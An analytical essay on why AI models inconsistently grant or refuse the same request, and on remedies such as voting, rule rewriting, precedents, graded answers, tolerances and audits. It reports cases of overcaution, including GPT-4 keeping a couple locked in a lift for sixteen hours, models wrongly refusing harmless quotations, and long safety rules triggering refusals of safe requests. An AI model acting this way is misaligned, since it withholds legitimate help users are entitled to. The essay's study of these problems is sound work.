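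Greedy decoding also makes text less varied. A company could avoid that by keeping its usual temperature and computing the random seed from the text of the request, so that everyone who types the same words gets the same draws. But someone who wanted a second version of a limerick would then have to reword the request.

None of this helps if Ruth writes "quote" and Daniel writes "reproduce", and a temperature of zero can widen the gap between the responses they get. That setting also doesn't always produce the model's most common decision. If 40 per cent of sampled replies would start with "Sorry", 30 per cent with "Here" and 30 per cent with "Sure", the model would help 60 per cent of users under sampling but refuse them all at a temperature of zero.

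Greedy decoding's effect on mistakes depends on how common they are. If a model wrongly refuses Miriam's single sentence one time in fifty, greedy decoding will probably eliminate the error, but if the model refuses her most of the time, it will probably start refusing her every time.

### Majority voting

A company could instead have the model decide each request several times and follow the majority. If the runs are independent and each refuses with probability p, a vote of five ends in refusal with probability

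$$p_5 = p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2$$

The three terms are the chances of five, four and three refusals.

| Refusal probability, one run | After a vote of 5 | Discordance, one run | Discordance, vote of 5 | Discordance, vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.11 | under 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
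| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Five votes make refusal nearly certain for a request that the model already refuses 90% of the time, but hardly change the outcome for one that it refuses 60% of the time. Raising the refusal rate to 99% would take about 130 votes from 60% and about 13,500 from 51%, while no number of votes would change a rate of exactly 50%.

The model can reduce the computation by stopping once three runs agree, which takes 3.3 runs on average when p is 0.9 and 4.1 when p is 0.6. Each run also needs to produce only a decision, and the model writes one full reply at the end.

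Voting exaggerates any tendency the model already has. If it refuses a request 40 per cent of the time when the user writes "quote" and 60 per cent when the user writes "reproduce", taking the majority decision from five runs widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 37. The company could reduce this gap by having the model reword each request in several ways and vote across the versions, so that Ruth's and Daniel's requests produce much the same set of versions. But a rewording might drop a detail that matters, such as the user's statement that she wrote the novel.

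### Disagreement about what a rule means

Voting can't make decisions more consistent when the model is split 50:50 between refusing and helping, because the rule gives it no more reason to do one than the other. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) looks for a remedy in the rules themselves. It studies Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method in which a model criticises and revises its own replies using written principles. A model then judges which of two replies fits a principle better, and the developer trains on those judgments.

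He and colleagues compare this process to the American legal system. Writing the principles corresponds to legislation, judging replies against them to adjudication, and training on the judgments to enforcement. In law, agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations, and judges follow canons, the customary guides to interpreting a text. AI developers have nothing comparable, so a model may apply "minimize harm" only to physical harm in one case and also to hurt feelings in the next.

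To illustrate, the researchers asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. They told it that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown and that a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the couple in and was still refusing to open the doors after sixteen hours. It had considered whether imprisonment was also a harm and decided that the virus was worse.

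To measure ambiguity, He and colleagues show several interpreters the same rule and the same AI reply, and ask each whether the reply complies. They score the disagreement by its entropy:

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of interpreters who give answer $y$ (yes or no). The score is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. Among five interpreters, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97.

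In one experiment, five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google applied 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution to conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most divisive rule, which required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, split the models in 94 per cent of conversations. All five models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the disagreement.

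Vagueness may not explain all of the disagreement either. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and it is unclear whether a soup recipe breaks a rule that requires replies to recognize a right. He et al. point out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies at all. Some of the disagreement is probably about whether the rule applies, and we can learn little from that part about true borderline cases.

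### Telling models how to read a rule

He and colleagues then told the panel how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies adapted from legal canons. The "narrow" strategy follows the ordinary meaning of a rule's words, and the "broad" one follows the rule's purpose, as Fuller wanted for the truck in the park. They tested the strategies on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had divided the panel most.

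| Rule | Disagreement with no strategy | With the best strategy | With the worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The most effective strategy varied by rule and reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. A broad reading of the rule about caution lowered disagreement from 0.56 to 0.48, while a broad reading of the rule about human control barely changed it. A company would therefore have to test strategies for each rule. Even the right strategy might not be enough for a copyright rule, because telling a model to follow the rule's purpose would direct it to protect the novelist's sales without specifying how many words would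 hurt them.

### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy He and colleagues tested was to rewrite the rule until different readings of it agreed. They had a single judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under all twelve strategies, in effect as twelve interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, the researchers showed the smaller model conversations that had caused disagreement and kept the wording that caused the least. In another, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with 80 per cent of the reward for agreement and 20 per cent for staying close to the original text.

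They selected five rules on which the twelve readings disagreed most, and tested the new wordings on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. Average disagreement fell from between 0.27 and 0.41, depending on the rule, to between 0.02 and 0.10 under the best revisions that kept the meaning.

The edits were small. The rule that a reply "must discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a rule that it "must not promote or condone" them. The new wording presumably allows the soup recipe, which neither opposes nor condones torture. It is also weaker, because a reply could now describe torture neutrally and comply.

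These results are encouraging, but they concern one model's readings of existing replies. The interpreters in the final test were the same twelve that had guided the rewriting, so we don't know whether other models or people would agree as much. He and colleagues also didn't train a model on the revised rules to see whether its refusals became more consistent. A low score shows only that the interpreters agree, and they could all be wrong.

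The rewriting model sometimes produced precise rules that were plainly wrong. One revision of the rule "minimize long-term risks for humanity" required every reply to include an original "safety-promoting song or rhyme". People can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but including one would do little to reduce long-term risks. Seven people checked the revisions for changes of meaning and rejected this one.

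A human check may not catch every such rule, though. One revision of a privacy rule forbade the model to disclose any personal information, "including but not limited to names". Read literally, that would stop it from telling Daniel who wrote the novel. Yet most of the annotators thought the revision largely kept the original meaning.

The company could clarify the copyright rule by replacing "substantial" with a number, such as 300 words. Ruth and Daniel would then get the same answer however they worded their requests, as long as the model or a separate program counted correctly. But 300 words can be an entire poem. The company could add exceptions for poems, song lyrics and the page of a mystery novel that names the murderer, but the rule would become long and still not cover everything.

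Long rules also have drawbacks. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, gave three open models either a detailed list of safety rules or a short rule with a few example cases. The detailed list made all three less helpful with safe requests. Jin and colleagues suggest that the list made the models focus on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

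The list didn't reliably prevent harm either. With it, the share of harmful requests that Deepthought-8B complied with fell from 6.2 to 1.6 per cent, but Llama 3 8B's share rose from 0.6 to 2.6 per cent. With the short rule and the cases, both models complied with 0.3 per cent. The researchers didn't test whether either approach made answers more consistent.

Clear rules and voting work well together. If a clearer rule raises the probability of refusing a request from 0.6 to 0.9, a vote of five can then raise it to 0.99, which the same vote couldn't have done under the old rule.

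### Collections of cases

Courts make vague rules clearer by deciding cases, and several researchers have proposed that AI developers do the same. *Case Repositories* (2023) describes a process in which experts, members of the public and language models assemble decided cases to guide a model alongside its written principles. Caputo, describing this approach, says people can often agree on what to do in a particular case when they can't agree on a principle. For example, a novelist and a librarian might both let a teacher have one page, although the novelist is thinking about sales and the librarian about education.

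Caputo has also suggested showing people who endorse a principle AI-generated examples of it and asking which ones match their understanding. He worries that a model would mostly generate examples close to the core meaning of the words. Those would be of little use here, because clear cases, such as quoting one sentence or refusing to reproduce a whole novel, don't need a precedent.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past cases guide decisions better than written rules. They used comments that moderators of three Reddit communities had kept or removed, and social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity. For each new item, a program retrieved 15 similar past cases. A person or a language model marked which were real precedents, and the decisions in those cases then determined the new one.

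In four of the five groups, people who used precedents matched the group's own decisions more often than people who used written guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points. For language models, the gain in the same four groups was 21 to 33 points. In the fifth group, a community that judges personal disputes, neither gain was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community may be more tolerant of ambiguous posts.

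The gains for people depended on making the precedents binding. Participants who read the same cases but could decide as they liked did no better than the guideline users in those four groups. Using only one or three past cases also gave unpredictable results, which suggests that the model's answer to Ruth would be a poor guide on its own.

Chen and Zhang measured accuracy, not whether like cases got the same decision. A method that always matched a consistent group would also be consistent, but one that matched the group 80 per cent of the time could still treat two nearly identical comments differently.

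### Precedents that repeat mistakes

A more recent experiment shows how strongly precedents can influence borderline decisions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide refund requests and similar claims under written policies. They chose requests that one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had both approved and denied across four tries. They showed three nearly identical past cases with each request and varied only the decisions recorded for those cases.

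One customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed a feature the shop had advertised. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when the past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. Across 65 requests under the researchers' paraphrases of nine real companies' and agencies' policies, switching the past cases from denied to approved raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points. On invented policies, the rate rose by 54 points for DeepSeek and about 31 for two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

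Precedent therefore seems able to change borderline decisions that a small vote can't. If a service recorded its answer to Ruth and showed the model several such answers when Daniel asked, he would probably get the same answer she did. But the models followed the recorded decisions whether or not they were right, so one early mistake could spread to everyone who asked later. Peters feared that errors would accumulate this way in courts.

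When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions and left only the facts of the past cases, DeepSeek approved a request 26 percentage points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak by comparison. This didn't seem to make its decisions more accurate, since the difference was about as large for requests that human judges would have approved as for those they would have denied. Daniel's request for 300 words might look excessive next to requests for 50, so two users with the same request could get different answers if the service retrieved different past cases for each.

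A service could guard against mistakes by having the model decide each past case again before using it, a check that Yao and colleagues also try. This takes an extra run per case, and for a borderline case the new decision may be as random as the old one. It might be better for people to choose a modest number of borderline requests and decide them deliberately. They would also have to keep these precedents from being extended, one similar request at a time, until they cover the whole novel.

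### Graded answers

A company can also leave some inconsistency in place but reduce its effects. If the model gives Ruth the full passage and Daniel two sentences with a summary, Daniel loses less than if the model refused him outright.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give answers of this kind. An earlier model, o3, had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. In one example, o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The details could do the same harm however the request was worded.

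The new method, called safe completion, judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose quoting Daniel's whole passage scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, quoting two sentences with a summary scores 0.7 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1, so training favours the partial answer. A refusal that includes an explanation and suggests alternatives can also score well for helpfulness.

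OpenAI compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale.

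Part of that last gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety information or alternatives a higher one. Ratings from human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, are better evidence. In the controlled comparison, they judged 90 per cent of the new model's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the other model's 30 per cent, and rated the rest as ties.

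Yuan and colleagues collected four answers to each prompt, but their averages don't show how often those four differed. Partial answers could increase discordance, the usual measure of inconsistency. Suppose that a full answer is worth 1 to the user, a partial one 0.6 and a refusal 0. If a model gives full answers and refusals equally often, its discordance is 0.5, and the average difference in value between two users' answers is also 0.5. If it gives all three kinds of answer equally often, discordance rises to 0.67, but the average difference falls to 0.44. If it gives full and partial answers equally often and never refuses, discordance is 0.5, but the average difference is only 0.2.

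*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a smaller change, which makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests are refused. The AI would still refuse Daniel, but it would give him an explanation and some alternatives.

Neither approach removes the need to judge what counts as harmful. OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing depends on whether an answer would give "meaningful facilitation", which has borderline cases too. Partial help is also little use to someone who needs an exact answer. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous can't use general advice about taking care with medicines. If the advice sounds complete, she may be worse off than after a refusal, when she would at least know to look elsewhere.

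## How much inconsistency is defensible?

Even if a company uses all of these remedies, its model may still sometimes grant and sometimes refuse the same request, so the company has to decide how much of that variation to accept. The professions are an obvious place to look for a standard, because researchers have measured how often qualified people decide the same case differently.

### How much qualified people disagree

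In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report on an insurance company whose underwriters set prices for identical policies. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman on the experiment that first interested him in the subject. About 50 specialists read the same realistic case, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and each put a dollar value on it. The researchers compared two specialists by dividing the difference between their prices by the average of the two prices.

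According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?*, the median difference between quotes in the insurance audit it describes was 55 per cent, so two quotes that averaged $10,000 might have been $7,250 and $12,750. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43 per cent. In a survey of 828 senior executives, the median estimate of how much expert judgments would vary was 10 per cent.

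*Noise*, an earlier article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), describes similar audits at two unnamed financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day valuing two to four of them. Nobody told the employees that the study was about reliability. On average, two employees' valuations differed by 48 per cent at the first firm and 60 per cent at the second. Employees with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as the rest.

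The decision whether to send someone to prison is more like a boundary decision, since the answer is yes or no. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced defendants from identical written files. Twenty of the files came from real cases meant to be typical of the judges' work. In 16 of those 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all, and they still disagreed in 12 after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five most severe and five least severe sentences in each. The length of sentences also varied, and in one case from the extortion and racketeering category they ranged from three years to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine.

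In a counterfeiting case, at least 12 of the 48 judges, but fewer than half, chose prison. Two judges picked at random would therefore have disagreed about prison at least 38 per cent of the time. As a rough comparison, if an AI model refuses a request about a quarter of the time, two of its responses to that request would differ on whether to refuse about 38 per cent of the time.

Nearly all the judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, and Partridge and Eldridge found no pattern that explained this. They thought the experiment might exaggerate the disagreement a little, since judges probably take more care when a real person's freedom depends on the decision. But the experiment also left out one source of disagreement, because in practice different probation officers describe similar defendants differently.

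*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how often officials in the same office granted asylum to people from the same country. These were real decisions, so the officials didn't have identical files, but clerks assigned the applications at random and each official should have received a similar mixture. At the immigration court in Miami, Colombians had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. If those two judges had heard the same cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 in every hundred.

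These studies show how much inconsistency exists, but most of the people who discovered it didn't find it acceptable. Executives at the two financial firms had expected differences of 5 to 10 per cent, and agreed that they couldn't tolerate what the audits found. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues mention that a disparity of 17 per cent, or about five months, in federal prison sentences was once considered large enough to justify a law imposing sentencing guidelines. A company that defends its model's inconsistency by pointing to underwriters or asylum judges is therefore comparing the model with systems that many people wanted to reform.

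### Bias, noise and the right answer

Kahneman's main objection to noise is that it causes mistakes. On Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, he said that an insurer whose quote is too high will probably lose the customer to a competitor. This assumes there is a right price for the quote to exceed. If there is, a standard formula divides the average squared error into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

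Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation, which measures how far the judgments spread around their own average. Suppose the right premium is $1,000 and two underwriters quote $900 and $1,300. Their average is $1,100, so the bias is $100. Each quote is $200 from that average, so the noise is $200. The quotes miss the right premium by $100 and $300, and the average of the squared errors is 50,000. This equals the bias squared (10,000) plus the noise squared (40,000), so noise accounts for four fifths of the total.

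The same formula works for a yes-or-no decision if refusal counts as 1 and help as 0. When the right answer is to help, it becomes

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The left side is the share of people the model wrongly refuses. On the right, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the squared noise, which is half the discordance. If the model refuses Miriam's single sentence one time in fifty, the error is 0.02, of which 0.0196 is squared noise, so her complaint about a wrong refusal is almost entirely about noise.

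An insurer can reduce the spread of its quotes without changing their average, and its total error will fall. An AI company can't do this with a single yes-or-no request, because changing how often the model refuses changes both the bias and the noise. If the model wrongly refuses Miriam 90 per cent of the time, the squared bias is 0.81 and the noise is 0.09, for a total error of 0.9. Refusing her every time would eliminate the noise but raise the total error to 1.

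Measuring noise doesn't require knowing the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with a shooting range where the targets have been erased and only the shots remain. If the shots are widely scattered, they can't all have come close to the bull's-eye, wherever it was. Collins states the assumption behind this: "Two inconsistent decisions cannot both be right." That holds for two prices when only one is correct, but it may not hold for a borderline case, where the rule may permit either answer.

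If both answers are acceptable, $p(1-p)$ still measures how much the model's answers vary, but it doesn't contribute to any error, so the company can't claim that reducing it will make the model more accurate. The company needs another reason to reduce it, such as Daniel's comparative complaint, and Marmor and Perry disagree about how much that complaint matters.

Suppose a case has a right answer that nobody knows, and the company thinks helping and refusing are equally likely to be right. Consistency would spare users from being treated differently, but the company shouldn't expect it to reduce the number of mistakes. If its model refuses half of a thousand users who make the same request, it will make 500 mistakes whichever answer is right. If it refuses all of them, it will make either no mistakes or a thousand, which also averages 500.

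### Is it enough to be no noisier than people?

A company might argue that its model's inconsistency is acceptable if people are just as inconsistent. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared the consistency of models and people in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to models including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and checked how similar the answers remained when they paraphrased or translated a question, asked a related one, or switched between multiple-choice and open-ended versions. They also tested 165 people.

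The models were fairly consistent by all of these measures. Yang said in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) that the models were sometimes more consistent than the human participants. Both the participants and the fine-tuned models (those given later training to prepare them for users) were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

Those models are now more than two years old, and they were answering questions about their views, not requests for help. Moore told Stanford HAI that people often don't want perfect consistency, because they want models to express a range of ideas. That makes sense for a question about euthanasia, and a model can even present several views in one reply. But giving Ruth the passage and refusing Daniel doesn't express a range of ideas, and Daniel gets no benefit from the difference.

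Suppose models were also more consistent than people at boundary decisions. A library might then use one to replace the staff who decide how much of a novel readers may photocopy. If two librarians would disagree about a request 30 per cent of the time, and two runs of the model only 20 per cent, the model would treat readers more consistently. That is a good reason to prefer the model to the librarians, but it doesn't justify a disagreement rate of 20 per cent if the company could reduce it to 5 per cent for a trivial sum.

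Reducing variation between people's decisions often has serious drawbacks. In *Learning to live with unequal justice*, a response to *Refugee Roulette*, Legomsky argues that we may have to accept large differences between asylum judges because the alternatives are worse. Quotas, or punishments for judges whose decisions are unusual, would make decisions more consistent but would damage judges' independence. Legomsky expects disparities to persist because judges are human, the subject is emotional and ideological, and legislators can't foresee every set of facts.

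Only the last of these reasons clearly applies to an AI model. A company that lowers its model's temperature isn't interfering with an independent court. It can also measure the effect easily, by collecting thousands of answers in an afternoon, changing the setting, and collecting them again, whereas the judges in the sentencing study handed down roughly as many sentences as they normally would in half a year. The company can then make the change for every user at once.

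People can't be rerun in this way, because they may remember the case. When researchers have given professionals the same problem twice, the answers can differ a great deal. Kahneman and colleagues report that software developers' estimates of how long the same task would take, made on two separate days, differed by 71 per cent on average. When pathologists assessed the same biopsies twice, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.61.

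In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony distinguishes noise within one person's judgments from noise between people who do the same job. Two runs of one model are more like one pathologist looking at the same case twice than like two judges. Partridge and Eldridge deliberately measured only differences between judges, so their figures are a lenient standard for a single model. Comparing those figures with the differences between several companies' models would be fairer.

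The human comparison is also awkward for anyone who recommends machines for their consistency. Kahneman and colleagues call consistency the key advantage of algorithms, since a formula always returns the same output for the same input. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm? No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias* (2022) makes a similar case for government agencies. A model that samples its answers gives up some of that advantage. If people's noise was the reason for using a machine, the company behind the model can't defend the model's noise by pointing out that people are noisy too.

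But this reply is weaker when the model's answers split close to 50:50, because rerunning the model and taking a vote won't settle the request. The company may have to rewrite its rule or ask people to decide the case, which involves some of the same difficulties courts have.

### What a tolerance should depend on

A sensible limit on inconsistency should therefore vary by request, depending first on whether the request is really borderline. Every refusal of Miriam's sentence is a mistake, so the only excuse for occasionally refusing her is that preventing it would be too burdensome. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues similarly distinguish between parts of an asylum decision. They would expect experienced officials to differ little over whether an applicant's story, if true, qualifies for asylum, and somewhat more over whether it is true.

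The stakes for the user matter too. The nurse's question about a painkiller may be as borderline as Daniel's request, but an unexplained refusal could hurt her patient. If an answer is worth ten times as much to her as the passage is to him, a discordance of 0.03 on her question creates the same average gap in value between two users as a discordance of 0.3 on his request.

Wrongly answering a question can also be harmful, and repeated attempts make it more likely. If one answer does most of the damage, even fairly consistent refusals give little protection. Suppose a model refuses a question about a dangerous virus 95 per cent of the time. Its discordance is only 0.095, but someone who asks 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. To keep that chance down to 1 per cent, the model would have to answer at most about once in 2,000 runs, for a discordance of 0.001.

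Inconsistency is easier to excuse in the case of the novel because users can try again. If the refusal probability is 0.5, seven out of eight users will get the passage within three attempts. But this helps only people who know they can try again, and a company that relies on it should probably tell them.

Inconsistency also does less harm to users who can switch to another product. A company could therefore reasonably set a stricter limit on inconsistency for products it sells to schools, whose teachers may have no alternative, than for an app that people choose for themselves.

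Finally, variation is harder to excuse when it is cheap to remove. If the model refuses a request 90 per cent of the time, taking the majority decision from five runs reduces discordance by about 0.04 per extra run. If it refuses 60 per cent of the time, the reduction is only about 0.01 per extra run. A company has little excuse for not paying for a few short runs in the first case, but in the second it might do better to spend the money on clarifying the rule.

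These considerations can support different answers, but they all support less variation. The nurse has a strong reason to want the dose, and the company has a strong reason to withhold it from someone who wants to poison a relative. Refusing half the people who ask serves neither purpose well, because some nurses get nothing and a poisoner can ask again.

### A worked example

The table shows one possible tolerance. The numbers are invented, and a company could defend different ones. Each ceiling applies to repeated runs of the same request.

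| Kind of request | Example | Highest discordance | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clearly should help | One sentence of a novel | 0.02 | At most 0.01 |
| Model clearly should refuse | The whole novel | 0.02 | At least 0.99 |
| Borderline, low stakes | Three hundred words | 0.32 | At most 0.2 or at least 0.8 |
| Borderline, high stakes | A dangerous dose of a painkiller | 0.10 | At most about 0.05 or at least about 0.95 |

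For clear cases, the refusal probability has to be high when the model should refuse and low when it should answer. Otherwise a model that wrongly refused Miriam every time would pass, because its discordance would be zero. The limit for the whole novel would also be much too loose for instructions that could kill many people. A model that answered such requests once in a hundred runs would give the instructions to 18 per cent of those who asked 20 times.

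The ceiling of 0.32 for three hundred words allows some variation but rules out a refusal rate near 50 per cent. If the model refuses half of these requests, the company has to make it refuse either more or less often. It could clarify the rule until the model refused 30 per cent of the time, then take a majority vote of five runs to reduce the discordance to 0.27. Some users would still be refused a passage that others received, but the company could defend this by pointing to the low stakes and the cost of further improvement.

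The company would have to apply the ceilings to each request separately, because average discordance can be low even when the model handles some requests very inconsistently. Suppose the company tests 100 borderline requests, and the model makes the same decision every time on 80 of them but complies at random half the time on the other 20. The average discordance is only 0.10, but two users who make the same request from those 20 get different decisions half the time.

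Systematic differences need a separate rule, with a tolerance of zero. Suppose the model refuses 20 per cent of requests for three hundred words, whatever the user's surname. Two users with different surnames will get different answers 32 per cent of the time. If the model instead refuses 10 per cent of users with local surnames and 30 per cent of those with foreign ones, a pair with one user from each group will get different answers 34 per cent of the time. That rate is only two percentage points higher, although one group is now refused three times as often as the other.

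A tolerance of zero means that the company accepts no difference in decisions caused by a surname or a synonym, though it may not manage to remove every one. The gap between how the system treats "quote" and "reproduce" may never quite disappear, but the company should treat it as a defect and keep trying to reduce it, rather than count it as part of the random variation it allows.

Numerical tolerances have some precedent. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted an official as unusual if their asylum grant rate was more than 50 per cent above or below their office's average. If the office average was 30 per cent, rates from 15 to 45 per cent fell within the limit. The researchers admitted that any limit was "necessarily arbitrary", and thought that 10 or even 20 per cent would leave too little room for ordinary differences between cases.

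Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board used a limit of this sort in the late 1990s. When two regional offices' asylum grant rates for people from the same country differed by more than 30 percentage points, the Board checked whether the officials had current information and encouraged them to discuss their decisions. The number of countries with large gaps fell from more than ten to one or two. An AI company could also use its ceilings as a signal to investigate, without claiming that everything just below them was fair.

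### Calling too many cases borderline

The higher ceiling for borderline requests gives a company an incentive to call requests borderline. Suppose it tests 1,000 kinds of request, and its reviewers class 900 as clear and 100 as borderline. Among the clear ones are 80 that the model ought to answer but refuses 15 per cent of the time. Their discordance is about 0.26, far above the 0.02 ceiling for clear requests. If the company reclassifies all 80 as borderline requests with low stakes, they pass, even though the model still refuses 15 out of every 100 people who ask for something like Miriam's sentence.

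A company that excuses inconsistent decisions by calling the requests borderline might believe its own excuse. Models do seem to vary more on borderline requests, so engineers could take variation as a sign that a request is borderline. But a model's decisions can also vary because of an alarming word in the request or a flaw in its training. If variation alone is enough to make a request borderline, the company can excuse any inconsistency this way.

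Reviewers should therefore classify the requests before anyone sees how the model answers them. For each request they call borderline, they could write down the best reason for helping and the best reason for refusing. It would be hard to write a convincing reason for refusing Miriam. Classifications by reviewers from outside the company would be more credible, since employees know which ones would help the company's model pass.

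A company could also cheat in the other direction, by classing many requests as borderline and refusing them all, which would reduce their discordance to zero. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues describe how the US Board of Immigration Appeals decided in favour of 37 per cent of asylum applicants in 2001 and 13 per cent the next year, amid changes to its members and procedures. Comparing officials only with their colleagues wouldn't reveal such a shift if they all became stricter together. The company should therefore publish how many requests it classes as borderline and how many of those it refuses, as well as how often the answers differ.

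Honest reviewers will disagree about some classifications because the borderline region has no exact edge. The company could make the placement of that edge matter less by tying the ceiling to how often reviewers disagree, up to the fixed limit. If nine out of ten reviewers would help with a request, two of them picked at random would disagree 20 per cent of the time, so the ceiling would be 0.20. If all ten would help, as they presumably would with Miriam, only the small allowance for clear cases would remain, and the company could raise the ceiling for her request only by finding reviewers who would refuse her a single sentence.

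## How could consistency be audited?

A ceiling on discordance is useful only if someone can measure whether a model stays under it. Most of the measuring is sending requests and counting refusals, which is simple. Choosing the requests and deciding which are alike takes more judgment, and the auditor has to do both before seeing any answers.

### Choosing and pairing the requests

An auditor of the copyright rule would collect requests that the rule doesn't settle, varying the amount of text, the kind of book and the user's stated purpose. The collection also needs clear cases at both ends, such as Miriam's single sentence and the whole novel, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look consistent.

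It would be circular to call requests borderline because the model refuses them about half the time, and this method might not find many such requests anyway. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorted requests into levels, and models refused 0.3 per cent of those at the third level and 57 per cent at the fourth. But each model had at most one request that it refused between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. The 57 per cent came from averaging requests that models usually refuse with others they usually answer.

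Next, several people judge which requests are alike. A hundred requests form 4,950 pairs, so the auditor would pick a few hundred and ask whether any difference between the two requests in each pair matters under the rule. The judges shouldn't see the model's answers, because someone who knows that it accepted "quote" and refused "reproduce" can probably think of a reason to treat the words differently. The auditor would then keep only the pairs that nearly everyone called alike. If request A is like B and B is like C, the auditor shouldn't infer that A is like C, because small differences can add up until a request for a single sentence is paired with a request for the whole book.

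Language models could do some of this work, though perhaps not reliably. Jordan gave models requests without their answers and had them classify each request by whether a full answer would provide something usable, such as instructions, or only an opinion or explanation. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0 per cent of 2,490 requests, while one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI agreed on only 75.9 per cent of another 399. The second group contained requests that had received mixed answers, so it may have been harder to classify, but an auditor's borderline requests would be hard too.

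### Running the requests and labelling the answers

The auditor sends each request many times, each time in a new conversation, to the product people use, with its system prompt and filters in place. Lipphardt and colleagues found differences between web pages and APIs, so it makes sense to test both.

Recording a model's name is often not enough to identify the version tested. In Jordan's main experiment, only one of the nine models had a name tied to a fixed version. The other eight names referred to whatever version the company was running at the time, so a later audit under the same name might test a different model. The recorded settings can also be wrong. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a customer sends and gives no warning. An auditor who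 requested a temperature of zero could therefore mistakenly report the results as coming from greedy decoding.

The order of the requests matters too. If the auditor sends every "quote" request on Monday and every "reproduce" request on Tuesday, and the company updates its model overnight, any resulting change in the answers will look like an effect of the wording. Sending the requests in random order over several days avoids this.

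An audit can also lose refusals by mistaking them for technical faults. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, a refused request came back with a separate refusal status and no text. Software that treated the empty response as a fault and retried the request would erase the refusal from the record. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues retried failed calls up to three times and excluded those that kept failing. This seems harmless for career advice but would be risky for requests that a filter might block.

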